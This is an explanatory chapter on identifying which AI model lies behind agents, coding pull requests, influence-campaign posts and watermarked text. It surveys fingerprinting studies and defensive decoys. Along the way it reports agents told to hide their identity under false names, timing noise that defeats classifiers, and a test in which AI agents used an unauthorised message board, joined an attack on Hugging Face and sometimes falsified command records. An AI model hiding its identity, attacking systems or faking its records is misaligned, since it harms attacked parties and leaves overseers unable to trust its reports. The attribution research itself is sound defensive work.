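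## Identifying the model behind an agent

An agent is a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Besides any messages and code, it leaves a record of clicks, commands, tool calls, pauses and attempts to recover from errors. A developer who runs a coding agent can see nearly all of this. A website's operator can see the clicks and their timing, and the victim of a cyberattack can see only what reached its own machines.

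An agent's records can contain little prose. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentProv* that some services return only a structured tool call, such as the name of a calendar tool and the details of a meeting, and discard any text the model wrote around it.

### The harness

The harness is the software that turns a model into an agent. It supplies the standing instructions, controls how much of the earlier work the model receives, runs the tools, returns results and errors to the model, and determines when to stop. Claude Code and OpenCode are harnesses for programming. Many harnesses can run several models, and the same model can run in several harnesses.

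An agent's trace depends on both the model and the harness. If an agent gives up on a slow command after 30 seconds, the harness may have imposed the limit. If it runs the tests after every edit, that behavior may come from the model or from instructions in the harness. Running several models in one harness shows how they differ, but those differences may change in another harness.

### Watching an agent browse

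Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, tested whether a website can identify a visiting agent's model without asking it anything. They ran 14 models in the Midscene.js harness on two sets of Wikipedia questions and two sets of Amazon shopping tasks. A script on each page recorded clicks, scrolls, keystrokes and other events. The researchers turned each session into 41 features, such as the average pause between clicks, and trained a classifier on 75 to 150 sessions per model for each task.

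The classifier's highest reported F1 score was 96%, for ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite on one set of questions. F1 combines the share of a model's sessions that the classifier recognises with the share of its attributions to that model that are correct. The average F1 over all 14 models was 73–79%, depending on the task, compared with about 7% for guessing.

Accuracy rose with the number of events the classifier saw:

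| Events observed | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| 5 | 12% |
| 10 | 27% |
| 30 | 41% |
| 50 | 56% |
| 75 | 68% |
| 100 | 72% |
| Whole session | 75% |

Each keystroke counts as an event, so typing a 20-letter search can produce 20 events. The classifier was trained on whole sessions, and some of its features are totals, such as the number of clicks, which are always low early in a session. A classifier trained on sessions cut to the same length might need fewer events.

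Accuracy also fell sharply when the task, the website or the harness changed. The harness tests used only six models, so random guessing would be right about 17% of the time.

| Source of the training sessions | Models | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Same task | 14 | 73–79% |
| Other task on the same site | 14 | 41–56% |
| Both tasks on the same site | 14 | 71–81% |
| Other site | 14 | 26–30% |
| Same harness | 6 | 80–83% |
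| Other harness | 6 | 10–21% |
| Both harnesses | 6 | 74–81% |

The second harness, Browser Use, gives the model the page's underlying text as well as a screenshot, which may explain why the same model behaves so differently in it. Training on both harnesses restored most of the accuracy, so a website needs reference sessions from each harness its visitors use, rather than a single fingerprint that works in every harness.

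The most informative features were timings, especially how much the pauses varied and how long the agent took to make its first action. Timing also depends on the servers that run the model. When Lugoloobi and colleagues switched three open models to different serving software, F1 was still 83–84%, but they didn't vary the hardware or its location. Adding random delays between actions sharply reduced accuracy until the researchers retrained the classifier on delayed sessions. The retrained classifier relied more on where the agent clicked and which keys it used.

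Recognising a model that was not on the list was much harder. The researchers left out each model in turn and measured how often one of its sessions looked less familiar than a session by a listed model. Most models scored above 60%, where guessing would give 50%. Seed-2.0-Lite, the easiest model to identify when it was on the list, scored only 38–47% on three of the four tasks when left out. On those tasks, its sessions looked more familiar than those of listed models more than half the time, so a website would probably have attributed them to the wrong model.

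### Asking the agent to choose

A website can learn more about an agent by asking it questions. *CAPTA* (Yan, Huang and Duan, 2026) disguises these questions as a CAPTCHA, the kind of test websites use to keep out automated visitors. The agent has to answer multiple-choice questions with no correct answer before it receives the data it came for. Asked 20 times to pick a colour of the rainbow, DeepSeek V4 Flash always chose red and Claude Sonnet 5 always chose blue.

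The answer options matter as much as the question. When the researchers asked four models to choose a shape for a board-game token, all four chose "meeple", a small wooden figure. After the researchers removed that option, one model mostly chose a knight, another a thimble, another a cone and another a car. CAPTA uses another language model to search for sets of options that separate the candidate models in this way.

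It then applies the likelihood calculation described earlier. The researchers ask each candidate every question about 50 times and estimate the probability of each option as

(times chosen + 1) / (answers collected + number of options)

Adding one to each option's count prevents an option that a model never chose from getting a probability of zero. If one model chose "red" in all 50 answers and another never did, a single "red" favours the first by 51 to 1, or 3.9 nats. Two such answers to different questions would be enough for odds of 1,000 to 1. CAPTA needs more than two because most questions distinguish between only some of the candidates.

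Among 25 models answering without a harness, CAPTA identified the right one 91.7% of the time after five answers and 99.0% after ten. It needed 21 answers to reach 99% for every model, mainly because Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 have similar preferences.

Yan and colleagues also tested seven of the models in four harnesses, using one set of reference answers for all of them. Average accuracy was 94.1% with ten answers and 99.7% with 30. Accuracy was lowest for Claude Sonnet 5 in the OpenClaw harness, at 67.1% with ten answers and 96.5% with 30. OpenClaw includes a warning not to trust outside content, which may have changed the model's choices. Changing the harness still hurt CAPTA far less than it hurt the browsing features, perhaps because little in a harness would influence a choice between a thimble and a cone.

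To test CAPTA on unknown models, the researchers removed five of the 25 models from its list and set a threshold that would reject about 5% of sessions by listed models. With 30 answers, CAPTA rejected 89.9% of sessions by unlisted models and correctly identified 94.7% of those by listed ones. This test didn't involve a harness either.

### Setting a coding agent a task

A developer can give an agent whole tasks and watch how it completes them. LIDAR, the method of Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, uses three small programming tasks, each in two versions:

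- The agent fixes a bug, and only the second version tells it to run the tests before finishing.
- The agent runs the tests and fixes a bug, but in the second version the first test run fails with a temporary error.
- The agent changes a function to match a written specification, and in the second version one of the existing tests contradicts the specification.

Two agents can produce the same fix in different ways. In one comparison, DeepSeek V4 Pro edited the file and replied, Kimi K2.7 reread the file first, and MiniMax M3 looked at related code and ran the tests. LIDAR records these choices as 272 features, including the order of actions and whether the agent's report of a successful test matches a test it ran. It combines six runs into one sample and compares that with 15 reference samples per model from the same harness.

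One sample was enough to identify the right model out of 24 in 91.4% of cases in OpenCode, 98.9% in OpenHands and 96.3% in mini-swe-agent. (An earlier version of the study apparently covered 36 models and two harnesses, and some later work cites those figures.) Using only one version of each task, which meant three runs instead of six, lowered average accuracy from about 95% to 88–91%. LLMmap, which relies on written answers, reached only 45–57% in the same harnesses.

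To test LIDAR on unknown models, the researchers put 16 models on the list, used four others to develop a rejection rule, and kept four more for the final test. LIDAR correctly identified 71–76% of samples from listed models and wrongly accepted 12–15% of samples from the final four. Four models are too few to show how LIDAR would handle new releases in general. LIDAR also needs separate reference samples for each harness, and the researchers have not tested it on agents with unknown harnesses.

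### Watching an agent repair its mistakes

In *AgentTrace*, Zhao, Wu and Zhang (2026) deliberately make an agent's tool calls fail by telling the agent to copy an awkward string exactly into a call, such as an identifier containing an invisible character. Models divide such strings into tokens differently, and some garble the copy. The tool then rejects the call, the harness returns an error message, and the model tries again.

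AgentTrace records the type of the first failure and the order of the repairs. For each candidate model, it estimates how often one kind of repair follows another, then uses these probabilities to score the whole sequence. Llama 3 8B often cut the string short and failed again, while Llama 3 70B more often marked the special characters so that the tool would accept them. The two models share a tokenizer, and the first failure alone distinguished them no better than guessing. Adding the repairs raised accuracy to 93%.

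The test used six candidate models, all from 2024, in one fixed harness. All except GPT-4o had instructions to claim to be GPT-4o.

| Strings to copy | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 65.2% |
| 3 | 78.4% |
| 5 | 86.5% |
| 10 | 92.8% |
| 50 | 96.0% |

Zhao and colleagues did not test unknown models. Their method depends on models' errors, so a harness that cleans up the strings before passing them to the tool would remove some of the evidence. Newer models may also make fewer errors.

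### Checking an advertised model by its tool choices

AgentProv checks only whether an agent service runs the model it advertises. It gives the model a task and several tools that can do it, such as a request to schedule a meeting and three calendar tools with different names. It then compares the service's choices of tool with those of a trusted copy of the advertised model.

If the trusted copy chooses the first of two tools 80% of the time and the service chooses it 50% of the time, the squared differences add up to 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. AgentProv combines these totals over 20 situations, then uses shuffling to check whether chance could explain the difference, as Model Equality Testing does with text.

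With 50 tool choices in each situation, for a total of 1,000 from each source, AgentProv detected the difference in all 630 pairings of 36 open models and raised no false alarms in 36 comparisons of a model with itself. When the researchers added a provider's instructions to an unchanged model, AgentProv wrongly reported a substitution in 7% of tests, compared with 67% for Model Equality Testing.

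The test can detect a substitute that nobody has sampled before, because it flags any large enough difference from the expected model. It doesn't identify the substitute, but the tool choices may give a clue to its family, because models from the same family usually preferred similar tools.

### Seeing only the effects of an attack

The victim of a cyberattack by an AI agent can't set the agent a task or read its messages. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) works around this with decoy services that attackers must interact with to get what they want. One decoy holds passwords and keys for a power company's substations. It opens a session only if the agent names its model, then requires written records, such as a risk assessment, before releasing the keys.

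The method identifies the model from everything that one attack sends to the decoy. The researchers tested 15 models in up to four harnesses on seven kinds of attack. Agents often gave several model names, including those of retired models, so the method ignores a list of common false names and accepts the first plausible name that remains. This identified the right model in 84–90% of attacks.

If an attack yields no plausible name, the method compares the character sequences in the agent's writing with those of each candidate model. Using writing alone, it identified the right model in 36–54% of attacks. Accuracy fell by only three or four percentage points when the researchers tested the method on a harness they had left out of the reference sample. With names and writing combined, accuracy was 90–92%.

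The researchers then told six models to hide their identity and give a particular false name. The agents did so in 92% of attacks, and accuracy based on names fell from 95% to 8%. Accuracy based on writing fell only from 81% to 77%. (These figures are higher than the 36–54% partly because the reference sample covered the same harnesses and tasks.) Ignoring any name that wasn't on the list of candidates restored combined accuracy to 79%. This worked because none of the three false names was on the list. An attacker who told Kimi K3 to call itself Grok 4.6, which was on the list, would get past the rule.

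The study doesn't measure how often the method rejects unknown models. Its writing classifier always picks the nearest candidate, even when the text comes from an unknown model. A declared name, however, can reveal a model nobody has sampled. In a small live deployment, one decoy identified an attacker as DeepSeek V4.1 running in DeepSeek Harness, neither of which was in the experiments.

Another decoy identifies the harness. It shows the agent three passwords or access keys in different formats. Hermes Agent and OpenClaw each hide some of these formats from the model, while OpenCode and Claude Code hide none, so the one the agent later uses helps identify the harness. The decoy also delays a response for 150 seconds to see when the harness times out. Together with a check on whether the harness runs several commands at once, these clues identified the right harness in 92% of attacks. An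 investigator who knows the harness can choose matching reference traces.

Pasquini and colleagues also describe Trace, an earlier method that uses only the shell commands an attacker types. It identified the correct model family in 98% of sessions, but it was tested on only seven models in a single scenario.

### How much evidence each method used

| Method | Unit of evidence | Units used | Candidates | Result | Unlisted models |
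|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lugoloobi and colleagues | Page event | 100 | 14 | 72% average F1 | Mostly weak detection |
| CAPTA, without a harness | Multiple-choice answer | 10 | 25 | 99.0% correct | 90% rejected, with 30 answers |
| CAPTA, in four harnesses | Multiple-choice answer | 30 | 7 | 99.7% correct | Not tested |
| LIDAR | Set of six task runs | 1 | 24 | 91–99% correct | 85–88% rejected |
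| AgentTrace | String to copy, with repairs | 10 | 6 | 92.8% correct | Not tested |
| AgentProv | Tool choice | 1,000 | One claimed model | All substitutions detected | No list needed |
| Shibboleth | Whole attack | 1 | 15 | 90–92% correct | Rejection not measured |

A single LIDAR sample contains six complete tasks, each with many decisions, so one sample can provide more evidence than ten multiple-choice answers. The methods also differ in how hard their data is to collect. A website can record 100 clicks and keystrokes without the agent noticing, while an investigator using LIDAR has to control the computer the agent runs on.

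### Commits and pull requests

The only trace of a coding agent is often the work it submitted. On GitHub, this is usually a pull request, a proposed set of code changes with a description and one or more commit messages. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) examined 33,580 pull requests from five agents: OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. A classifier using 41 features of the commits, descriptions and code identified the agent from one pull request with an F1 of 97.2%. Codex stood out for multi-line commit messages, Copilot for detailed descriptions, and Claude Code for its use of comments and conditional statements.

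These are product names. Cursor and Copilot let users choose between models from several labs, so identifying Cursor doesn't identify the model that wrote the code. A harness can also prescribe the format of commit messages, in which case that part of the fingerprint comes from the harness. The 97.2% therefore doesn't show how well anyone can identify a model from a piece of code.

*AgenTag* (2026) used the same pull requests, along with 6,618 by human authors, to recognise agents missing from the training data. It can add a new agent from a few labelled examples. The code changes added almost nothing to the other evidence in any of the four representations tested. Code may still be useful by itself, since it may repeat information in the description. But if a maintainer has rewritten the description and merged the commits into one, most of the evidence may be gone.

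The labels in such datasets can also be wrong. *AgenTag* notes that the account that submits a pull request doesn't reliably show who or what wrote it, and according to the earlier study, some of its 6,618 "human" pull requests may contain agent-written code. Deciding whether several code samples share a source is a different problem that doesn't require naming the model.

### Declared and inferred identity

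All these methods except the declared names in Shibboleth infer a model's identity from its behaviour. An agent, a developer or a provider may also declare the model's identity, and some declarations are much stronger evidence than others.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Name the agent gives | The agent sent that name | Whether the name is true |
| Label in a commit | A person or program added the label | Which model wrote the code, and how much of it |
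| Developer's signature on a commit | The holder of the key signed this exact version | Who or what wrote it |
| Provider's signature on an output | The provider vouched for this exact output and any model name signed with it | Whether the provider named the right model |
| Provider's log | The service recorded this output under that model name | Whether the record is accurate, and what happened to the text later |
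| Behavioural match | The agent acts more like one candidate than the others | Whether an unlisted model acts the same way |

How reliably an agent names its own model depends on where it gets the name. When Yan and colleagues asked 25 models to identify themselves, only 20 of 250 answers gave the exact model, and DeepSeek V4 Flash called itself GPT-4o mini every time. In the Shibboleth experiments, agents correctly named their model at some point in 89% of attacks. One likely reason is that a harness stores the name of the model it is set to use, and the agent can look it up.

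The same setting may supply the name in a commit label. If a reseller advertises Claude but serves a cheaper model, the harness will record "Claude" and the label will be wrong, even though nobody who worked on the code lied. Wang and colleagues cite an audit of resold models in which 11 of 24 endpoints failed an identity check, and in one case a service sold as GPT-5 was GLM-4-9B. A signature doesn't solve this problem if the reseller does the signing. The LIDAR study mentions TrustedARI, a system that uses cryptographic records to support claims about the path between the user and the model.

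Suppose a commit is labelled as written by Claude Opus 5.5, but a behavioural test of the developer's coding service suggests that the service runs Kimi K3. If Anthropic's own log contains the output, the label is almost certainly right, and either the test was wrong or the service has since changed. If the requests went through a reseller whose log only repeats the advertised model name, the log is no further evidence for the label. In that case, the test is better evidence than the label unless the service has changed since the commit.

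## Attributing many short messages as a set

An influence campaign can consist of thousands of social media posts, each too short to attribute. A 25-word post is about 33 tokens long. Modarres and colleagues' classifier usually attributed heavily edited text to the wrong model even when the text was 50 words long. Posts also tend to lack the headings and stock openings that help identify a full chatbot answer.

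Pooling the posts can help. Suppose there are two candidate models, and each post provides an average of 0.2 nats of evidence for the one that wrote it. By the bell-curve rule given earlier, a single post would favour the right model only 62% of the time. But 35 posts, fewer than 900 words in total, would reach odds of 1,000 to 1 on average, and with 82 posts, 95% of sets would reach those odds.

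This calculation assumes that one model wrote every post and that each post adds independent evidence. Real campaigns often break both assumptions.

### Coordination, a single model and a named model

The statement "Claude wrote this network's posts" combines three claims, which need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Other explanations to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts acted together | They share registration details, or repeatedly post the same links within minutes of each other | Unconnected people reacted to the same news or copied each other |
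| One model wrote the posts | The posts are more alike than posts by different models on the same topics | A shared prompt, editor or translation tool made them alike |
| That model was Claude | The posts fit Claude better than any other plausible source | An unlisted model writes like Claude |

Messages written with the same model are poor evidence of coordination, because millions of people who have never met use the same few chatbots. A closely coordinated team may also use several models.

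### Why 1,000 posts can be worth only ten

Posts from one campaign often share a prompt. In June 2026, OpenAI described ChatGPT accounts, probably based in China, that generated comments claiming that data centres were raising families' electricity prices. Comments like these share a subject and perhaps instructions about tone and length. If those instructions make ChatGPT write more like Claude, they will do so in every post. More posts from the same prompt then give a more precise estimate of the prompt's effect but little more evidence of which model wrote them.

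The correlation between posts' scores measures how strongly they tend to err in the same direction. If every pair of posts has the same correlation ρ, the average score of n posts is only as precise as the average of this many independent posts:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

For 1,000 posts with a correlation of 0.1, this is 1,000 / 100.9, or about 10.

| Posts collected | No correlation | Correlation 0.001 | Correlation 0.01 | Correlation 0.1 |
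|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 91 | 50 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 91 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 909 | 99 | 10 |

At 0.2 nats per post, treating 1,000 posts as independent gives a total of 200 nats, or odds with 87 digits. With a correlation of 0.1 between posts, the same 1,000 give about 2 nats, or odds of 7 to 1, and adding more posts from that prompt would never raise the odds to 1,000 to 1.

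Sampling more varied posts helps much more than sampling a larger number of them. If the 1,000 posts came from 50 unrelated prompts, with 20 posts each and a correlation of 0.1 only within each prompt, they would provide about as much evidence as 345 independent posts. An investigator seldom knows the prompts, but posts on different topics, from different dates and from different accounts are less likely to share one. A few posts from each topic, week and account are therefore a better sample than everything from the campaign's busiest day. Each group of reposts or near-duplicates should count as one post. The drawback of sampling over a long period is that the operators may have changed models or the provider may have updated the one they used.

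An investigator can test the method by having each candidate model write several dozen small campaigns, each with different instructions, and counting how often the method attributes a whole campaign correctly. Each simulated campaign counts as one test, even if it contains a thousand posts.

Knowing the prompt removes much of the problem, because the investigator can run every candidate model on it. Separate answers to the same prompt are independent, but comments within a single answer are not, because the earlier comments influence the later ones. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network, that sometimes used ChatGPT to generate batches of short comments. Accounts on X and Telegram that seemed to be in different parts of the world then posted them.

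### How Anubis tests a set

Canonne, Pote and Sarkar (2025), in *Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models*, developed a tool called Anubis for attributing a whole set of samples. It tests whether a target model wrote most of the set or very little of it, and the user chooses what these mean, such as at least 90% and at most 20%. Anubis needs no training, but it does need new samples from the target model and the probability that the model assigns to any given text. It works as follows:

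1. Draw as many new samples from the target model as there are in the questioned set.
2. Calculate the probability of every sample, questioned or new, under the target model.
3. Sort the samples into buckets by probability, each covering a factor of two. One bucket might hold samples with probabilities between 1/8 and 1/4, and the next those between 1/16 and 1/8. The rarest samples go into a leftover bucket.
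4. Compare how the questioned and new samples are spread across the buckets, using running totals. If the largest gap between the totals exceeds a threshold, reject the target as the main source.
5. Within each bucket, compare how often each exact text occurs among the questioned and new samples. Reject the target if these counts differ too much.
6. If the set passes both tests, conclude that the target wrote most of it.

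The threshold in step 4 allows for sets that mix samples from the target and another model. Suppose a set written entirely by the other model would produce a gap of 60 percentage points. If that model wrote only a tenth of the samples and the target wrote the rest, the gap would be about 6 points. If it wrote nine-tenths, the gap would be about 54 points. A threshold of 30 points separates these two cases. If each model wrote half the set, the gap could fall on either side of the threshold, and Anubis gives no guarantee for such sets.

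The number of samples matters because chance alone can produce a gap. With 1,000 samples on each side, chance produces a gap of more than about 6 points at most 5% of the time. With 100, that threshold rises to 19 points.

Canonne and colleagues tested Anubis on computer code, using three small open models. Each model wrote 2,000 solutions to each of 164 short Python problems. For each problem, they replaced up to 90% of Stable Code's solutions with solutions by a target model, either DeepSeek-Coder or CodeGemma. They then measured how often Anubis scored a set written mostly by the target above a set written mostly by Stable Code, where guessing would give 50%. Anubis did so over 90% of the time when the target had written at least 90% of one set and at most 20% of the other. It did worse when the two shares were closer together or the sets were smaller. The smallest sets had 500 samples,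 and they describe the results with 1,000 as at least 80% reliable.

These numbers don't carry over to social media posts. Every solution in a set answered the same known problem, whereas a campaign's prompts are usually unknown and varied. Step 5 would also stop working. If a text occurs a times among the questioned samples and b times among the new ones, it contributes

[(a − b)² − a − b] / (a + b)

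to the total. A text that occurs only once contributes (1 − 1) / 1 = 0. Short programs can recur word for word, but 25-word posts rarely do unless someone copies them. The result would then depend almost entirely on step 4, and another model's posts could pass if the target found them about as probable as its own. Length would affect the result too, since every extra token lowers a text's probability.

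Canonne and colleagues note that Anubis also needs the target model's probabilities, so it can't be used with Claude or other services that don't provide them.

### Several models, translation and editing

Suppose GPT wrote 700 of a campaign's 1,000 posts and Claude wrote the other 300, and each post provides an average of 0.2 nats of evidence for its true source. The total is 140 − 60 = 80 nats in favour of GPT. An investigator who assumed a single source would be practically certain that GPT wrote everything, and would be wrong about 300 posts.

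Estimating each model's share is safer. The average score in this example is 0.08, which is 70% of the way from −0.2 (all Claude) to 0.2 (all GPT), so the estimated GPT share is 70%. With 1,000 independent posts, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way. If the posts are so correlated that they provide only as much information as ten independent ones, the margin covers the whole range from 0% to 100%.

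Campaigns that mix models are a practical concern. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that the company was increasingly disrupting groups that seemed to use several AI models. One operation, probably Russian, used ChatGPT to write video prompts that appeared to be for other companies' models.

Translation can replace all the wording that attribution relies on. The accounts linked to Rybar also used ChatGPT to translate material. If a person writes a post in Russian and ChatGPT translates it, the English wording comes from ChatGPT. If ChatGPT writes the post and another program translates it, the wording may reflect that program more than ChatGPT.

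A human editor can make posts from several models look like the work of one. If the same person shortens every post and removes the dashes, the posts will share that person's habits whichever model wrote them. Anubis tolerates some samples that come entirely from another source, and its experiment tested this by replacing whole samples. This tolerance doesn't solve the problem when someone edits every post, because none of them is then an unaltered sample from the target.

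An investigator can group the posts by language, format or account and score each group separately to check whether they came from more than one model. If the English posts resemble GPT's writing and the Persian ones resemble Claude's, pooling them would be a mistake.

### Circular grouping

The investigator should not form those groups from the style scores. Suppose a platform screens 10,000 accounts with a test for Claude's style that wrongly flags 2% of human accounts. Even if people wrote every post, the test would flag about 200 accounts, which would resemble each other because the test selected them for a common style. Presenting that style as evidence of a network would be circular, and pooling the scores would make the mistake look like overwhelming evidence.

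Investigators should group accounts by something other than wording, such as registration details, shared links or posting times, before comparing their style. The comparison should include unrelated accounts that post about the same subjects. If investigators have already grouped the accounts by style, they need other evidence that the accounts belong together.

Testing new posts from the same 200 accounts would only partly solve the problem. It would clear accounts that the test flagged because of a few unusual posts. But someone whose natural style resembles Claude's will probably write the same way in the new posts and be flagged again.

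### How OpenAI attributed actual campaigns

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian campaign in Latin America and an Iranian one that used fake journalists. Press accounts indicate that OpenAI linked the campaigns to ChatGPT through its own records. According to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI knew which languages the operators used in their prompts, what they asked for and that they connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location. Because OpenAI had access to the accounts, it did not need to infer ChatGPT's involvement from style. Neither Antoniuk nor NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) mentions a stylistic analysis or leaked prompts.

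The evidence about who ran the campaigns was weaker. The Russian accounts appeared to be in Russia, and their operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors. Antoniuk writes that the evidence suggested a connection to an organisation known as Politology or La Compania, but that OpenAI did not attribute the campaign to a specific group. NPR reports that OpenAI thought the Iranian campaign looked like the work of a company for hire, but couldn't identify the company.

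The operators' own reports were useful, but the operators sometimes took credit for events they had not caused. They also claimed to have tricked schools in Peru into holding activities about Ukraine. A Peruvian news report confirms that one such event took place, but not who was behind it.

Pooling everything the campaigns published would have given confusing results. Much of the material from the Russians' fake research centre was original work by local employees. The Iranian operators used ChatGPT to improve long articles, and mixed human and machine writing is hard to attribute. The Iranians' batches of English and Persian comments would have been better suited to pooling.

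In other cases, the accounts' contents helped show that they were coordinated. KPBS (2025) describes an operation that OpenAI named Sneer Review, whose operators used ChatGPT to write a performance review explaining how they had set it up and run it. OpenAI found that the social media accounts' behaviour closely matched the procedures in the review. That match links the ChatGPT accounts to the wider network, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT wrote every post.

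In August 2026, OpenAI exposed a campaign promoting the International Burke Institute, which Paganini (2026) describes as a fake think tank in *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*. The investigation began with AI-generated social media posts and led OpenAI to a website containing copied academic work. The news report *OpenAI blocked ChatGPT accounts linked to Russia for covert influence campaign* says that the operators wrote their prompts mainly in Russian, requested text mainly in English, and told ChatGPT to remove traces of a Russian author. The prompts therefore gave much better evidence of the operators' origin than the finished posts could.

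An outside investigator can't read a provider's records of prompts and outputs but can ask the provider to search them for particular posts. Twenty-five words are too few to identify a model by style but often enough for an exact search, because two writers rarely produce the same 25 words by chance. The match has to be in the model's output, because a user may have pasted an existing post into a prompt. A failed search proves little, because the operators may have edited the post or used another company's model.

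### METR's investigation of a shared message board

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI test exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and many of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined which models were responsible in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It concluded that about 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal OpenAI model and about 5% were GPT-5.6 Sol, but it could not rule out a small contribution from other models.

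This attribution also came from provider records. OpenAI searched its transcripts for the board's address and found it in 1,074 from the internal model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. METR then traced messages back to the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. METR had no access to the internal model, so it couldn't confirm the model's identity by questioning it.

The messages alone would have been poor evidence of which model wrote them. Agents consistently began them with "zz", a convention of the board that doesn't distinguish one model from another. By the end of the period METR studied, agents had published keys for signing messages under 19 names, and METR counted 429 signed messages, but a signature doesn't show which model holds the key.

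To check whether the transcripts were complete, METR tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to their authors. It found the exact action that produced 93 of them and linked six more to an agent without finding the action. METR concluded that the agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. With one message in 100 left unattributed, the sample alone supports a figure of at least about 95%. The search also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR found often unreliable at this kind of analysis. About 7% of the transcripts contained some falsified records of commands, although the only cases METR found were small tests.

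An earlier set of about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, was much less complete. OpenAI later checked the set and estimated that it covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. The transcripts were accurate enough to attribute the messages they covered, but they left out most of the authors. METR discovered the gap by taking a random sample of messages and looking for the matching transcripts. An investigator can do the same with any set of provider records.

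## Text that carries a watermark or a hidden message

A provider can prepare for attribution by adding a watermark, a pattern detectable with a key, to the text its models generate. Text can also contain a hidden message, which a sender conceals in ordinary-looking writing for a recipient who shares a secret key. In either case, an investigator has three separate questions to answer:

- Does the text contain a signal?
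- What information does the signal carry?
- Which model wrote the text?

If Claude translates a Russian novel into English, the translation contains Claude's watermark even though a person wrote the novel. A hidden message might identify its sender without indicating which model generated the text.

### Counting favoured tokens

Many current watermarks build on a design by Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

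1. The key and the previous token determine which half of the vocabulary to favour for the next token. The favoured half is called the green list.
2. The software adds a constant δ to the model's raw score for every favoured token, which multiplies that token's probability relative to the others by exp(δ).
3. The model draws the next token from the adjusted probabilities.

With δ = 2, the factor is 7.4. Suppose "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely and only "overcast" is on the green list. The watermark raises the probability of "overcast" from 50% to 88%. If "grey" were 99.9% likely without the watermark, it would still be at least 99.3% likely with it, so the watermark rarely forces an unsuitable word.

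The detector needs the key but not the model. It works out the green list at each position and counts the favoured tokens. In text written without the key, each token has an even chance of being favoured, so the count g among T tokens has an average of T/2 and a standard deviation of √T/2. The score is the number of standard deviations above the average:

z = (g − T/2) / (√T/2) = (2f − 1) √T

where f is the share of favoured tokens. Unmarked text exceeds a score of 4 about once in 32,000 texts. Solving for the length gives

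T = [4 / (2f − 1)]²

If 75% of the tokens are favoured, a score of 4 takes 64 tokens, and if 60% are favoured, it takes 400. These lengths again give an average score of 4, so about half of marked texts score lower. Detecting 95% of marked texts takes about 118 tokens when 75% are favoured and about 790 when 60% are.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested the method on 200-token continuations of news-like text by a small open model. With δ = 2, about 80% of the tokens were favoured, and the detector found 98.4% of the marked texts. With δ = 1, it found 77%. Most of the texts it missed at δ = 2 were ones where the model had little choice of next token, such as memorised passages.

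### When the false positive rate is wrong

The figure of one in 32,000 assumes that tokens are independent. If the watermark happens to favour "Obama" after "Barack", a human-written biography that repeats the name 50 times will contain 50 favoured tokens because of one coincidence. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore suggest counting each repeated sequence only once.

*Flip, Don't Shuffle* found that the scores of 4,000 unmarked texts didn't quite fit the expected bell curve, although their average and spread were close. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) warns that this kind of score can produce more false positives than the formula predicts. A small misfit matters most at the far end of the curve, where an investigator sets the threshold.

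Some detectors use a trained classifier instead of a formula. *TextSeal* (2026) avoids the one for Google's watermark because its output depends on the texts it was trained on, and a false positive can amount to a wrongful accusation.

A provider can check a watermark detection by scoring the same text with thousands of random keys it has never used. If many of those keys score at least as high as the real one, repetition in the text may explain the result. Testing the detection threshold on unwatermarked texts is slower, because confirming a false-positive rate of at most one in 32,000 would take about 95,000 texts with no false positives.

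### Testing 1,000 keys

A provider might use different keys for different models, or change them regularly. Checking a text against more keys makes it more likely that an unmarked text will score highly by accident. With 1,000 keys and a threshold of 4, about 3% of unmarked texts would match at least one.

The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable false positive rate by the number of keys. With 1,000 keys, an overall rate of one in 32,000 allows each key only one false match in 32 million texts, which raises the threshold to 5.41.

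| Keys tested | Score needed | Average length, 75% favoured | Average length, 60% favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 64 tokens | 400 tokens |
| 1,000 | 5.41 | 117 tokens | 730 tokens |
| 1 million | 6.54 | 171 tokens | 1,070 tokens |
| 4.3 billion | 7.69 | 237 tokens | 1,480 tokens |

Each thousandfold increase in the number of keys adds roughly the same amount of text, as it does when an investigator adds candidate models.

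The correction also applies to an investigator who asks several providers to check a text. If ten unrelated detectors each have a 1% false positive rate, about one unmarked text in ten will trigger at least one of them.

### The watermarks in Gemini and Claude

Google has used a watermark called SynthID-Text in Gemini since 2024. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) announced a version of the same method for Claude in August. The main reason is the EU AI Act, which has required new AI systems to mark their output since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December, according to the law firm Bristows. Another law firm, Freshfields, reports that the accompanying code of practice requires a watermark on free-form text of more than 200 tokens and exempts shorter text.

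SynthID-Text draws several candidates for each token from the model's ordinary probabilities. It uses a key and the preceding tokens to give each candidate a pseudorandom value, then picks one through a knockout tournament in which the higher value wins each match. The detector recalculates these values for the tokens in the text and averages them.

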